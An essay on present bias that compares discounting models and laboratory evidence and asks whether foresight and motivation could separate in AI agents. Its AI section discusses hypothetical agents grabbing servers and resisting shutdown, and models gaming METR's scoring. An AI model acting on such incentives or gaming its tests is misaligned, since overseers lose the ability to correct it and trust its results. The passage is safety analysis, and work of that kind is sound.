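# Human present bias as evidence that foresight and motivation come apart

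## What it means for foresight and motivation to come apart

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now, compared with everything that happens later. Economists and psychologists have studied it mostly in people, in how they save, eat, study and look after their health. A smoker, for example, can accurately tell her doctor what thirty more years of cigarettes would probably do to her lungs. She believes the risks apply to her, but she still goes outside and lights another cigarette.

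Foresight is the ability to predict the later consequences of an action, and motivational weight is how much a predicted consequence counts when a person chooses. Her case suggests that one can be strong while the other is weak, though they usually go together. Her foresight may be as good as the doctor's, but the illness she predicts counts for little compared with the next five minutes.

*Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski, 2025), a survey of the philosophical arguments, quotes David Hume's 1739 claim that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "my own acknowledged lesser good to my greater". The word "acknowledged" matters because it means the person hasn't miscalculated and knows which good is greater. Most of the book is about whether such a preference is rational. That is a separate question from whether people who foresee the greater good are sometimes more motivated to pursue the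 lesser one, since people can have preferences that nobody could defend.

Podgorski also distinguishes caring less about the future from being less sure of it. Someone may prefer dinner tonight at a favourite restaurant to a voucher for the same dinner in a year, because by then the restaurant might have closed or their tastes might have changed. Valuing the voucher less for those reasons is sensible forecasting. The probability of an outcome therefore belongs to foresight, and motivational weight is how much the outcome attracts someone once its probability is fixed. This distinction is easier to state than to measure, and Podgorski notes that researchers still disagree about how much of people's observed discounting of the future is a bias about time at all.

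An agent's capability horizon is the length of the longest task or plan it can carry out successfully. Its motivational horizon is how far ahead outcomes still affect its choices. Suppose the smoker is a civil engineer who can competently plan a bridge that takes eight years to build, and that her salary at the end of the month and next week's site meeting are enough to motivate her. Her capability horizon is then at least eight years, but her motivational horizon could be only a few weeks. We can test whether delay explains her smoking by asking what she would do if the illness came tonight instead of in thirty years. If she would put the cigarette away, she does care about her lungs, but the delay makes that concern count for less in her decision.

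### Four failures that look alike

People neglect later consequences for several reasons, and an observer often cannot tell from the behaviour alone which one applies.

Some people don't predict the consequences of what they do. For example, a family might buy a house beside a quiet stream without knowing that the stream floods about every ten years. They would have cared a great deal about the flooding if they had known.

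Others could predict the outcome but don't think of it at the time. For example, a traveller knows that his passport expires in March, and would say so if asked, but he books a flight for April without thinking of the expiry date.

A student knows that his exam is on Friday and that he'll probably fail unless he studies tonight. He has this in mind when he goes out with his friends instead, but he gives the consequence little weight.

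Finally, a person can fail to carry out a choice they have already made. A woman decides to file her tax return tonight to avoid a fine. She starts at eight, and at midnight the forms still don't add up. She cared enough about the fine to spend the whole evening on the return, but she lacked the skill to complete it.

Only the student lacks sufficient motivation. One sign of this is that the obvious remedies for the others (a flood map, a calendar reminder, an accountant) would not help him.

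Some cases are harder to classify than these examples. Suppose the woman shuts her laptop at nine to watch a film. She has made a new decision while still aware of the fine, so her case belongs with the student's, even though it could also be described as a failure to carry out her earlier decision. Forgetting is even harder to separate out, since people push unwelcome thoughts away. A smoker who takes care never to think about her lungs overlooks the consequence partly because of what she wants right now. It is safer to treat such cases as inattention unless someone reminded her of the consequence at the moment of choice.

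### What evidence of a separation has to show

Evidence that foresight and motivation have come apart has to meet three conditions:

1. The agent predicts the consequence correctly.
2. The agent has the prediction in mind when choosing.
3. The agent still gives it little weight.

Correct prediction is, in principle, the easiest of these to check. A researcher records what people expect and compares it with what happens, or with the best available estimate. To check attention, the researcher has to ask people what they are thinking about as they choose, or display the consequence next to the options.

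The weight a person gives an outcome is harder to measure, because nobody can observe it directly. A researcher infers it from the person's choice, after ruling out that the person doubted the outcome, was unable to act, or wouldn't care about the outcome at any distance. Calling the weight "little" also requires a comparison. The fairest is probably with the weight the same person gives the same outcome when it is close, or when all the options are far off.

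Choosing £50 today over £60 in a month does not by itself meet any of these conditions. The person might doubt that the £60 will ever arrive, or might not have thought about next month at all.

### Why the question comes up for AI agents

Many arguments that an AI agent would seek resources or resist shutdown depend on an assumption about how far ahead it values outcomes. The underlying idea, usually called instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals would find the same intermediate steps useful, such as staying switched on and gaining money or computing power. These steps require giving something up first and bring benefits later, so they appeal only to an agent that values benefits that far in the future.

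Suppose an agent can spend 2 units of effort today to gain control of an extra server, which will add 1 unit a day to the agent's output from day 11 onwards. If the agent gives full weight to outcomes up to day 30, it gains 20 units for 2 units of effort. If it gives no weight to anything after day 5, it spends the effort and gains nothing it cares about. In that case, the agent may know that the server would add to its output from day 11, but this knowledge gives it no reason to act.

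The same applies to shutdown. If the operators switch the agent off tonight, it loses whatever it would have achieved from tomorrow on. That gives it a reason to prevent the shutdown, unless it cares only about tonight. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, calls this kind of short-sightedness "myopia". A perfectly myopic agent would work on the current query or task and make no attempt to influence what comes afterwards, though it could still be good at prediction.

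A short motivational horizon weakens these incentives but does not eliminate them. Some ways of gaining control bring benefits quickly, and an agent halfway through a task has a near-term reason to stop people from interrupting it. A fast agent can also do a lot of scheming in an hour. An agent may also give later outcomes a little weight rather than none. If the agent in the example gives everything after day 5 a tenth of its full weight, the server's 20 units count as 2, exactly what the agent loses by taking it. If the server were slightly more productive, the agent would take it. Human present bias is mostly partial in this way, since people do save for retirement, though less than they meant to. A large enough delayed benefit can outweigh the discount, so anyone who argues that short-sightedness makes an agent safe has to show how small the weight is and how large the benefits are.

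### METR's time horizon measures capability

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced a well-known measure of the capability horizon of AI systems. This measure, the 50% time horizon, is the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

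METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. Skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks, which number over a hundred and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of the successful attempts. The model then makes six runs at each task. METR fits a logistic curve for the probability of success p against the human time t, which in its usual form is

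p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t)),

where a and b are the fitted constants. The 50% horizon is the time at which p equals one half, which works out as e^(a/b). Demanding 80% success gives a shorter horizon from the same curve.

The figures have risen quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The newsletter essay *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* put that model at roughly 16 hours, and METR calls its measurements on this set of tasks unreliable above that point. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already imprecise, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because, as Lee explains, the model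 could solve some of the hardest tasks METR had.

METR has since extended the set of tasks behind those readings. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's evidence to November 2026. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

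The hours are not a uniform scale of difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the spread between people.

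Measured capability horizons are shorter on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, on their own, 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) puts the 80% horizon on such work at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google, compared with 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and internal tasks are messier than METR's self-contained ones, so the gap doesn't show that either number is wrong. The growth looks solid, but no single value for current AI's capability horizon does.

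These numbers all measure ability. The hours in a time horizon are the working hours a human would need for a task, which indicate its difficulty. METR warns against reading them as the length of time an agent can act alone, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. METR also sets the goal and the test of success, and it tunes the software around the model beforehand to remove spurious failures, so that the score reflects what the model can do when given the task. Sometimes a model games the scoring instead of doing the work. Such a run might reveal something about the model's goals, but METR's reviewers look for these runs so that they can correct the scores. In its summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, METR (2026) wrote that it did not attempt to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties, meaning properties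 related to its goals and values.

An agent can finish a task that would take a person 16 hours without caring about anything 16 hours away. If it works several times faster than a person, it finishes in only a few hours. It may not need to care about an outcome even that far ahead if training has made each step attractive in itself, much as the engineer's monthly salary keeps her working on a bridge that takes eight years to build. Failing at even short tasks doesn't show that an agent lacks long-term concerns either. It might care intensely about the year 2100 and be unable to fix a bug that would take a person ten minutes.

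### Possible, likely, lasting

The human case might support any of three conclusions about AI agents, and they need different amounts of evidence.

The weakest claim is that a mind can be good at predicting the distant future without being moved by it. One solid human finding that meets all three conditions would be enough to establish this.

The claim that foresight and motivation are likely to separate in AI is much stronger. It needs support beyond the human example, namely some reason to expect that whatever produces present bias in people has a counterpart in the way developers train agents. People and trained models differ enough that nobody should take this for granted.

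Even if the separation is likely at first, it might not last. Companies want agents that can take on longer projects, and training agents for such projects could lengthen their motivational horizon along with their capability horizon. An agent that noticed its own short-sightedness might also try to correct it, as people do when they lock their savings away. Short-sightedness is therefore a reliable safeguard only if it lasts for as long as the agent is running.

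## Discounting models: forecasts and weights as separate quantities

Before asking whether real people foresee the future accurately and give it little weight, it helps to check that the description makes sense at all. Economists and psychologists have written it down as a formula. Let u₀ stand for how good the present period will be for someone, u₁ for how good the next period will be, and so on. The value of a plan, as the person sees it now, is

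U = u₀ + w(1)u₁ + w(2)u₂ + w(3)u₃ + …

Here w is the discount function, which gives the weight of an outcome according to its delay. The present has a weight of 1, and later periods usually have less. The u's are the person's forecast, and the w's are the motivational weights. A patient who learns that next year's operation will hurt more than he thought changes one of his u's. If he believes the news but is hardly moved by it, the reason is the low weight he gives to next year.

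Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, used a formula of this kind to ask whether people keep to their own plans. He imagined someone who picks the best spending plan available today and is free to reconsider it later. Strotz concluded that they will generally drop the plan even if everything, including their income and tastes, turns out as they expected, so a bad forecast can't explain the change. He left risk out of the problem to keep it clear, but noted in a footnote that the probabilities belong inside the u terms, while the discount function stays outside them. This separation expresses in algebra Podgorski's distinction between being less sure of the future and caring less about it.

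### Three discount functions

Exponential discounting, the standard assumption in economics, sets the weight w(D) = δ^D, where D is the delay and δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, the weights after one, two and three periods are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, and each extra period reduces the weight by 10%.

Strotz proved that when weights depend only on delay, only exponential discounting lets a person keep to every plan. Suppose that in 1956 someone decides how to divide their spending between 1957 and 1958. In 1956 the two years have weights w(1) and w(2), but in 1957 they have weights w(0) and w(1). The original division is still the best one only if w(2)/w(1) equals w(1)/w(0). The same reasoning applies to every pair of neighbouring years, so all these ratios must equal a single number, δ, and the weight at delay D is δ^D.

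The hyperbolic form is w(D) = 1/(1 + kD), where a larger k means steeper discounting. It came out of animal research in the 1960s, when the psychologists Shin-Ho Chung and Richard Herrnstein described animals' choices with a rule that made a reward's value inversely proportional to its delay. The psychologist George Ainslie pointed out that a curve of this shape makes preferences reverse, so that an animal or a person can prefer the larger, later of two rewards when both are far off and switch to the smaller one as it draws near. Economists sometimes use a more flexible version, (1 + αD)^(−γ/α). Its discount rate at delay D is γ/(1 + αD), which falls as D grows, and it approaches exponential discounting as α approaches zero.

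The third function has two parameters, β and δ. It gives the present a weight of 1 and every later period a weight of w(D) = βδ^D, so the weights run 1, βδ, βδ², βδ³. Phelps and Pollak introduced it in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth* (1968) to describe how a generation treats its descendants. Each generation counts its own welfare in full and multiplies the welfare of later generations by β. They called the case where β equals 1 perfect altruism, according to *Perfect and total altruism* (2008). A generation could know exactly how well its grandchildren will live and still care more about itself, so β in this setting isn't a forecasting error.

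Laibson (1997), in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, applied the same function to the successive selves of one person and named it "quasi-hyperbolic". Lecture slides by Laibson (2018) illustrate the inconsistency with β = 1/2 and δ = 1. Viewed from today, tomorrow and the day after each have a weight of 1/2, so the person values them equally. Once tomorrow arrives, its weight rises to 1, while the day after still has a weight of 1/2.

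Rasmusen (2008), in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*, plots the three functions together. With his parameter values (δ = 0.92 for the exponential, k = 0.1 for the hyperbola, and β = 0.8 with δ = 0.96 for the third), the weights are:

| Delay in years | Exponential | Hyperbolic | β-δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
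| 30 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

The β-δ agent is the least patient about next year, but it gives an outcome thirty years away about three times as much weight as the exponential agent does. Rasmusen concludes that it makes no sense to ask which kind of discounting is more patient overall.

### A preference that reverses

A β-δ agent with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 weights every future outcome at 70% of its full value, however distant. If the agent can have something worth 100 today or something worth 120 next period, it takes the 100, because the 120 counts for only 0.7 × 120 = 84.

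If both rewards come ten periods later, both are in the future and lose 30%, so the agent compares 70 with 84 and plans to wait for the 120. When the tenth period comes, the smaller reward is available immediately and counts for 100 again, so the agent takes it instead.

The agent never doubts that it will receive the 120, and values it at 84 in both comparisons. The value of the smaller reward jumps from 70 to 100 on the day it becomes available. Any later reward worth between 100 and about 143 (100 divided by 0.7) produces the same reversal, and anything larger is enough to keep the agent to its plan. In *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Laibson (2010) asks an audience whether they would prefer a 15-minute massage now or a 20-minute one in an hour, and whether they would choose the same way if both were a week later.

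A hyperbolic agent also reverses its preference, but more gradually. With k = 0.3, it prefers the 100 when it is available immediately (100 against 92) and with one period's notice (77 against 75). It prefers the 120 only from two periods away, and then only slightly (63.2 against 62.5). The β-δ agent with δ = 1 already prefers the 120 with one period's notice, because its model gives extra weight only to the present.

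O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, use this difference to interpret experiments. If researchers delay every reward slightly, so that none is immediate, a β-δ chooser should look consistent and a hyperbolic one should not. Some such experiments found choices close to exponential, which O'Donoghue and Rabin count in favour of the β-δ form. They also admit that economists adopted the form largely because it is easy to work with, and that few studies have compared the alternatives directly.

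The 100 and the 120 have to be amounts of enjoyment or relief rather than sums of money, because discounting applies to when people experience something, and they may not spend money when they receive it. Someone who can freely save and borrow should take whichever payment is worth more at the market interest rate, whatever their β, and decide separately when to spend it. This is a problem for experiments that offer people cash.

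### Four Saturdays and one report

A preference reversal can occur in a single decision. When the decision recurs, the agent's expectations about its own future choices also matter. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will be present-biased in the future, while a naive agent does not.

In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) describe someone who goes to the cinema every Saturday but must skip one of the next four visits to write a report for work. The films get better each week, from a mediocre one worth 3 to a good one worth 5, a great one worth 8 and finally a Johnny Depp film worth 13. Writing the report means losing the value of that week's film. The benefit comes later and is the same whichever week they choose, so it doesn't affect the timing.

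A time-consistent agent, with β = 1, compares costs of 3, 5, 8 and 13 and writes the report on the first Saturday. The other two agents have β = 1/2 and δ = 1, so a cost today counts in full and a later cost counts for half. They can only choose whether to write the report now or wait. The table shows what they compare each week and which Saturday they expect to write the report if they wait.

| Saturday | Cost of writing now | Waiting, to the naive agent | Waiting, to the sophisticated agent |
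|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 (Saturday 2) | 2.5 (Saturday 2) |
| 2 | 5 | 4 (Saturday 3) | 6.5 (Saturday 4) |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 (Saturday 4) | 6.5 (Saturday 4) |
| 4 | 13 | no longer possible | no longer possible |

The naive agent assumes it will carry out whatever plan looks best today. On the first Saturday, half of 5 is less than 3, so it goes to the mediocre film and plans to write the report next week. On the second Saturday, half of 8 is less than 5, so it postpones the report again. On the third Saturday, half of 13 is less than 8, so it postpones once more, runs out of time, and misses the film it most wanted to see.

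The sophisticated agent works backwards. It knows that on the third Saturday it would put the report off, since 6.5 is less than 8. Waiting on the second Saturday would therefore mean missing the Depp film, and it would rather lose 5 at once than 13 later, which feels like 6.5. On the first Saturday, losing 3 at once feels worse than losing 5 a week later, which feels like 2.5, so it waits and writes the report on the second Saturday.

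So the sophisticated agent misses a film worth 5 when it could have missed one worth 3. On the first Saturday it knows what every film is worth and exactly what it will do next, but it still waits because it gives that later loss only half weight. It meets all three conditions for a separation of foresight and motivation.

The naive agent gives up 13 and is a much less clear case. Its β is the same, and it knows the films just as well. The two agents differ in only one entry of the table, what happens if they wait on the second Saturday, and the naive agent gets that wrong. Accurate self-knowledge would have saved it 8 of the 10 units it lost by delaying. The extra delay therefore comes from failing to foresee its own behavior, although this mistake would do no harm without the bias, since an agent with β = 1 would have written the report in the first week whatever it believed about itself.

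This makes procrastination ambiguous evidence. A student who starts an essay five weeks late may have given the deadline little weight, or may have believed every evening that she would start the next day. In their 2015 article, O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that sophisticated present bias can't explain someone who predicts hundreds of times that she'll start a diet tomorrow and never does. They think people have some insight into their future behaviour but too little, so the habits that look most like present bias may often be partly due to poor forecasting.

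Even a slight bias can cause large losses for a naive agent. Fomin, Fraigniaud and Golovach (2020), in *Present-Biased Optimization*, describe an example that goes back to the economist George Akerlof. An agent can finish a task at cost c or pay a small cost x to leave it until the next day, and it delays whenever x + βc is less than c. Suppose the task costs 10, a day's delay costs 0.5, and β is 0.9. The perceived cost of delaying is 0.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.5, which is less than 10, so the agent waits and faces the same choice the next day. After a hundred days it has spent 50 units on delay and still has the task to do. O'Donoghue and Rabin proved that a sophisticated agent loses little from a small bias when the costs are immediate.

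### When better foresight makes the outcome worse

Self-knowledge can also do harm. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's second example, the task is immediately pleasant. The person now has a coupon for one of the four films and can't afford another. A time-consistent agent waits for the Depp film, worth 13.

The naive agent with β = 1/2 also plans to wait for it and values waiting at 6.5. That is more than the 3 available in the first week and the 5 in the second, but less than the 8 from the great film in the third week, so the agent uses the coupon then.

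The sophisticated agent knows it would use its coupon on the great film in the third week. In the second week, it would therefore compare the good film at 5 with the great film, which counts for 4, and choose the good film. It foresees this too, so in the first week it compares the mediocre film at 3 with half of 5, and uses its coupon immediately.

The sophisticated agent predicts every step correctly and ends up with 3 out of a possible 13, while the naive agent, which is wrong about its own future choices, gets 8. Better prediction alone therefore doesn't always make an agent act more for the long term. If the agent's weights stay the same, predicting better can lead it to take the nearest reward.

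Foresight can also make an agent with present bias look patient. In a third example, someone has to write a paper over a weekend. The finished paper is worth 12 if they write it on Friday night and 18 if they write it on Saturday or Sunday, and the televised sport they would miss is worth 3, 8 and 13 on the three days. A time-consistent agent chooses Saturday, which gives the best result, 18 − 8 = 10. A sophisticated agent with β = 1/2 knows that on Saturday it would postpone the paper, because writing it then would be worth 9 − 8 = 1 and waiting until Sunday would be worth (18 − 13)/2 = 2.5. On Friday it compares that 2.5 with 6 − 3 = 3 and writes the paper that night. Someone who saw only the early start might conclude that this agent cared about the future more than most.

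### Steep discounting without inconsistency

An agent can also give the future little weight without any present bias. An exponential discounter with δ = 0.7 prefers 100 today to 120 next period by the same margin as the agent with β = 0.7, 100 against 84. If both rewards are delayed by one more period, their values are 70 and 59, and the agent still prefers the smaller reward. This preference holds at every delay, so the agent never goes back on its plan and has no reason to bind itself. Rasmusen lists as a common confusion the belief that hyperbolic discounting just means being very impatient.

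These two agents have different motivational horizons. With δ = 0.7, an outcome ten periods away has a weight of 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. With β = 0.7 and δ = 1, it has a weight of 0.7, and so does an outcome a thousand periods away. In the earlier server example, if β is 0.7, the 20 units of later output count for 14, well above the 2 units the agent must spend on the server. With a lower β, a naive agent might keep putting it off. If δ is 0.7 per day, the server is worth less than a tenth of a unit to the agent, however long it runs, so the agent doesn't spend the 2 units.

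Short-sightedness would have to be steep discounting or a complete cut-off to reliably remove an agent's interest in resources. β-δ present bias reduces the weight of the whole future once and, if δ is close to 1, hardly reduces it further.

O'Donoghue and Rabin argue in the 2015 article that people are not steep exponential discounters, by working out what small amounts of impatience would imply. Someone who discounts exponentially and cares 1% more about today than tomorrow gives next year a weight of 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026, and so cares roughly 40 times more about now than about a year from now. A daily difference of 0.1% gives next year a more plausible weight of 0.69, but the same factor would have to apply between the seventh year from now and the eighth, and hardly anyone distinguishes between distant years so sharply. The argument relies on a judgement about what people are like,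 though most readers will share it. It also assumes that the small daily preference reflects the weight people give to tomorrow, and not doubt about whether tomorrow's reward will arrive.

Telling the two kinds of agent apart can take more than one round of questions. Strotz gives the example of champagne on 26 September, which might matter to him because the date is a certain distance away or because it is his birthday. Weights that depend on the calendar cause no inconsistency, even if they are very uneven, because they don't change as the date approaches. Rasmusen makes the same point about planning for his daughter in 2008. If he discounted by 10% a year up to 2015 and by 5% a year after that, he would still agree with the plan in 2014. If he always applied the 10% to the next seven years, he would keep changing his mind, even though both rules would give the same weights on the day he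 made the plan.

A person who takes 100 today over 120 next month, but prefers 120 in thirteen months to 100 in twelve, has not yet shown time inconsistency. They may need money this month in particular. To test for inconsistency, a researcher has to come back in twelve months and offer the second choice again, when the 100 is available immediately.

### Choices the formulas cannot explain on their own

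The sophisticated agent on its first Saturday is enough to show that forecasts and weights can be coherently separated. It always does what is best by its current weights. Strotz saw "nothing patently irrational" in someone who is at odds with their later self, provided they take the conflict into account. But the agent's accurate forecast and low weight are assumptions of the model, and a person or a machine could make the same choices without having either.

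Fomin and his co-authors interpret β as an error. They define present-biased agents as agents that wrongly anticipate the costs of future actions. They use the familiar formula, today's cost plus β times the later costs. With β = 1/2, their agent believes that a later task costing 10 will cost 5, while Laibson's agent knows that it will cost 10 but gives that cost half weight. If both agents choose by the same formula, a researcher can't tell them apart from their choices and would have to ask each agent what it expects the task to cost.

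A low β could also mean that a person gives the present too much weight, rather than giving the future too little. Rasmusen prefers to write the formula with a number above 1 on the present and no β on anything later. When β is 0.7, that number is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Multiplying the whole formula by a constant doesn't change which option ranks highest, so the two versions fit the same behaviour. Akerlof's account of procrastination is close to the second version. In his account, today's costs are vivid, and people give them more weight than they should by their own standards. Someone like that might care about the distant future as much as anyone but overreact to the present.

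Even as descriptions of behaviour, the formulas depend on many other assumptions. O'Donoghue and Rabin warn that present bias predicts nothing until a researcher has specified what people like, when they decide and what constraints they face. They think differences in how much people smoke, for example, have much more to do with tastes, prices and the influence of friends than with differences in β. Someone who mispredicts their own future tastes can also seem present-biased. The model also doesn't specify how long "now" lasts. If a person makes thirty slightly biased decisions in a month, a researcher who treats the month as one period will find a very large bias, and will then wrongly predict how the person would make a simple choice between now and next month.

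Strotz supposed that most people are born with discount functions that overvalue the near future, and that parents and social pressure teach them to plan consistently. His proof about consistent plans would hold even if this supposition were wrong.

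## Laboratory choices over money and work

To find out whether people discount the future as the formulas describe, researchers usually offer them a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, with stated amounts and dates. *Working Over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2013) gives a typical version. A person names the sum today that would be as good as $50 in one month, and then the sum in one month that would be as good as $50 in two months. Suppose the answers are $42 and $48. The wait is a month in both cases, but the person would give up $8 to avoid it when the earlier payment is immediate and only $2 when it isn't. If we treat dollars as units of enjoyment, δ is 48/50, or 0.96 a month, and βδ is 42/50, or 0.84, so β is about 0.88.

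This task largely meets the first two conditions for a separation of foresight and motivation. The participants don't have to predict what waiting will bring, because the researcher tells them, and they can see the later amount as they choose. It is harder to show that they turn it down because they give it little weight, rather than because they doubt they will receive it, are short of cash or struggle with the arithmetic.

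The economist Richard Thaler ran an early experiment of this kind in 1981. He asked people, for example, how much money in a month would be as good as $15 today, and he varied the delay. An exponential discounter who wants $20 after one month would want about $474 after a year, because each extra month adds another third. Thaler's participants were much more patient over long delays than a constant rate allows. The online textbook chapter *Exponential discounting anomalies* discusses his results alongside a 2002 review by Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, who plotted the discount factors from many published studies. People appeared more patient in studies with longer delays, but this relationship disappears when studies that covered a year or less are excluded. The β-δ formula predicts roughly this pattern.

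Thaler's questions were hypothetical. He thought about using real money but wondered whether people would believe that they'd get paid in five years.

### Why money is a poor test

A participant who suspects that the researcher will forget to send the later payment has a good reason to take the money now. The economists James Andreoni and Charles Sprenger showed that such doubts can easily lead to choices that look like present bias. When the sooner payment was certain and the later one had an 80% chance of arriving, people preferred the sooner one. When the sooner payment had a 50% chance and the later one 40%, people became more patient, although the later payment was still four-fifths as likely as the sooner one. Certainty seems to have attracted them, and outside the laboratory an immediate payment is usually the only certain one.

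Researchers can reduce participants' doubt about whether a payment will arrive. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, describe how Andreoni and Sprenger gave participants a business card to use if a payment didn't come. Andreoni and Sprenger also split the participation fee between the two payment dates, so that choosing a single date saved participants no trouble. With precautions like these, several teams found almost no time inconsistency over money on average. Even the older studies found less present bias than its reputation suggests. In one, about 47% of people were inconsistent, and 60% of the inconsistencies were towards the present. In another, the figures were 45% and 80%. So about 28% of participants in the first study and 36% in the second were present-biased.

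Even when payment is perfectly guaranteed, the earlier objection to cash remains, since people can save or borrow it. Suppose someone with $1,000 in savings can have $50 today or $55 in a month. However badly they want a good dinner tonight, they should choose the $55, pay for dinner from their savings and replace the money next month.

Most people probably don't reason like this. When two economists explained the argument to their participants and told them about outside interest rates, the participants' choices changed only slightly. Participants in the study by Augenblick and colleagues discounted money at between 40% and 140% a year, which is also hard to explain by the rates on savings accounts. Choices over money must therefore reflect something else about people, and Augenblick and colleagues acknowledge that measures of present bias based on money help to predict behaviour, for reasons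 they leave open. But researchers can't infer when a participant will enjoy the money just from the date it arrives.

### Snacks, Greek letters and Tetris

Food and unpleasant work avoid much of this difficulty because people experience them at a known time and cannot save the experience for later. Read and van Leeuwen (1998) had people choose a snack in advance and then, without warning, let them choose again on the day. Augenblick and colleagues count the changes people made as evidence of time inconsistency. The surprise is useful because nobody could have chosen the first snack to restrain themselves later. Hunger complicates the result, though, because someone who chooses after lunch for next Tuesday afternoon may make a forecasting error by not imagining how hungry they will be.

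Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger compared choices about work with choices about money in the same people. They recruited 102 people at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2012 for a seven-week experiment. The work was copying rows of blurry, meaningless Greek letters by clicking on a screen, and completing lines in Tetris. Each task took a little under a minute at first.

In week 1, participants used sliders to divide each kind of work between weeks 2 and 3. At a one-to-one exchange rate, they had 50 tasks to divide. At the other rates, each task they did in week 2 saved them between half a task and one and a half tasks in week 3. In week 2, just before the work began, they divided it again without seeing their earlier answers. They then had to carry out one of their decisions, chosen at random. Everyone who finished received $100 in week 7 regardless of how they had divided the work,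 so the payment gave them no reason to prefer either week.

Several details make this a better test of the three conditions than most. Participants had to do ten tasks of each kind before every decision, so they knew how tedious the work was. They had to log in on both dates, so postponing tasks didn't save them a session. The experiment also compares the weight each person gives next week's work with the weight the same person gave it when both weeks were still in the future.

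The researchers had usable answers from 80 people. Deciding a week ahead, these people assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2. On the day, they reduced this to 24.1. To turn the change into an estimate of β, Augenblick and colleagues assumed that on the day people minimise a total cost of

(e₁ + 10)^γ + βδ⁷(e₂ + 10)^γ,

where e₁ and e₂ are the numbers of tasks today and in seven days' time, the 10 stands for the compulsory tasks, and γ describes how quickly work becomes more unpleasant as it mounts up. For decisions made a week ahead, β cancels out. The estimates were 1.59 for γ, 1.000 for δ and 0.888 for β, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.033 on β. At the one-to-one rate, someone with these values would plan 25 tasks for each week. On the day they would do 21 or 22 and leave the rest for next week.

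For the money part, participants divided $20 between dates three or six weeks apart, and received anything due immediately in cash before they left the laboratory. Their β was 0.974. For the three-week delays alone it was 0.988, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1. The difference in β between work and money was statistically significant. The two measures were also almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so people's choices between cash payments did not help predict whether they would postpone the Greek letters.

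### Did people change their minds for a reason?

A participant who reduces today's work might simply have learned something since last week, such as that a friend is visiting or that an essay is taking longer than expected. Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, cite a proof by Strack and Taubinsky that this is a serious problem for experiments where people decide in advance and then decide again. Their preferences between options alone fit many different accounts of what they learned in between.

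Ordinary surprises should cancel out, because some people will have more time than they expected, but consistent optimism wouldn't. If most students imagine that next week will be quieter than this one, they will plan too much work for it and then cut back, even if they give every date equal weight.

The second half of the *Working Over Time* experiment partly tested explanations like this. In week 4, participants could choose whether they would probably have to carry out a decision made in advance (a 90% chance) or one made on the day. When the choice was free, 59% preferred to be held to their advance decisions. These people had earlier reduced their work by 3.6 tasks on the day, compared with only 0.9 for those who wanted to stay flexible. People who know that they tend to put work off have a reason to accept such a restriction, whereas an optimist who expects a quiet week sees no need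 for it and someone who expects surprises should want to avoid it.

The wish to be held to the advance decision was weak, however, and 91% of participants preferred flexibility when commitment cost 25 cents. Augenblick and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from the prices, because their method wasn't designed to detect small differences and most people seem to have taken whichever option paid more. The pattern among those who chose when commitment was free still counts against optimism as the whole explanation, though optimism could still be part of it.

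The random draw may also have made present bias look smaller than it is. In the first half of the experiment, each decision made on the day had only a 9% chance of taking effect, so moving a slider to avoid work usually made no difference to how much work a participant did. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide between 30 and 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made just before the work. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect. If other researchers confirm this, many published estimates understate present bias.

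### How large the bias is

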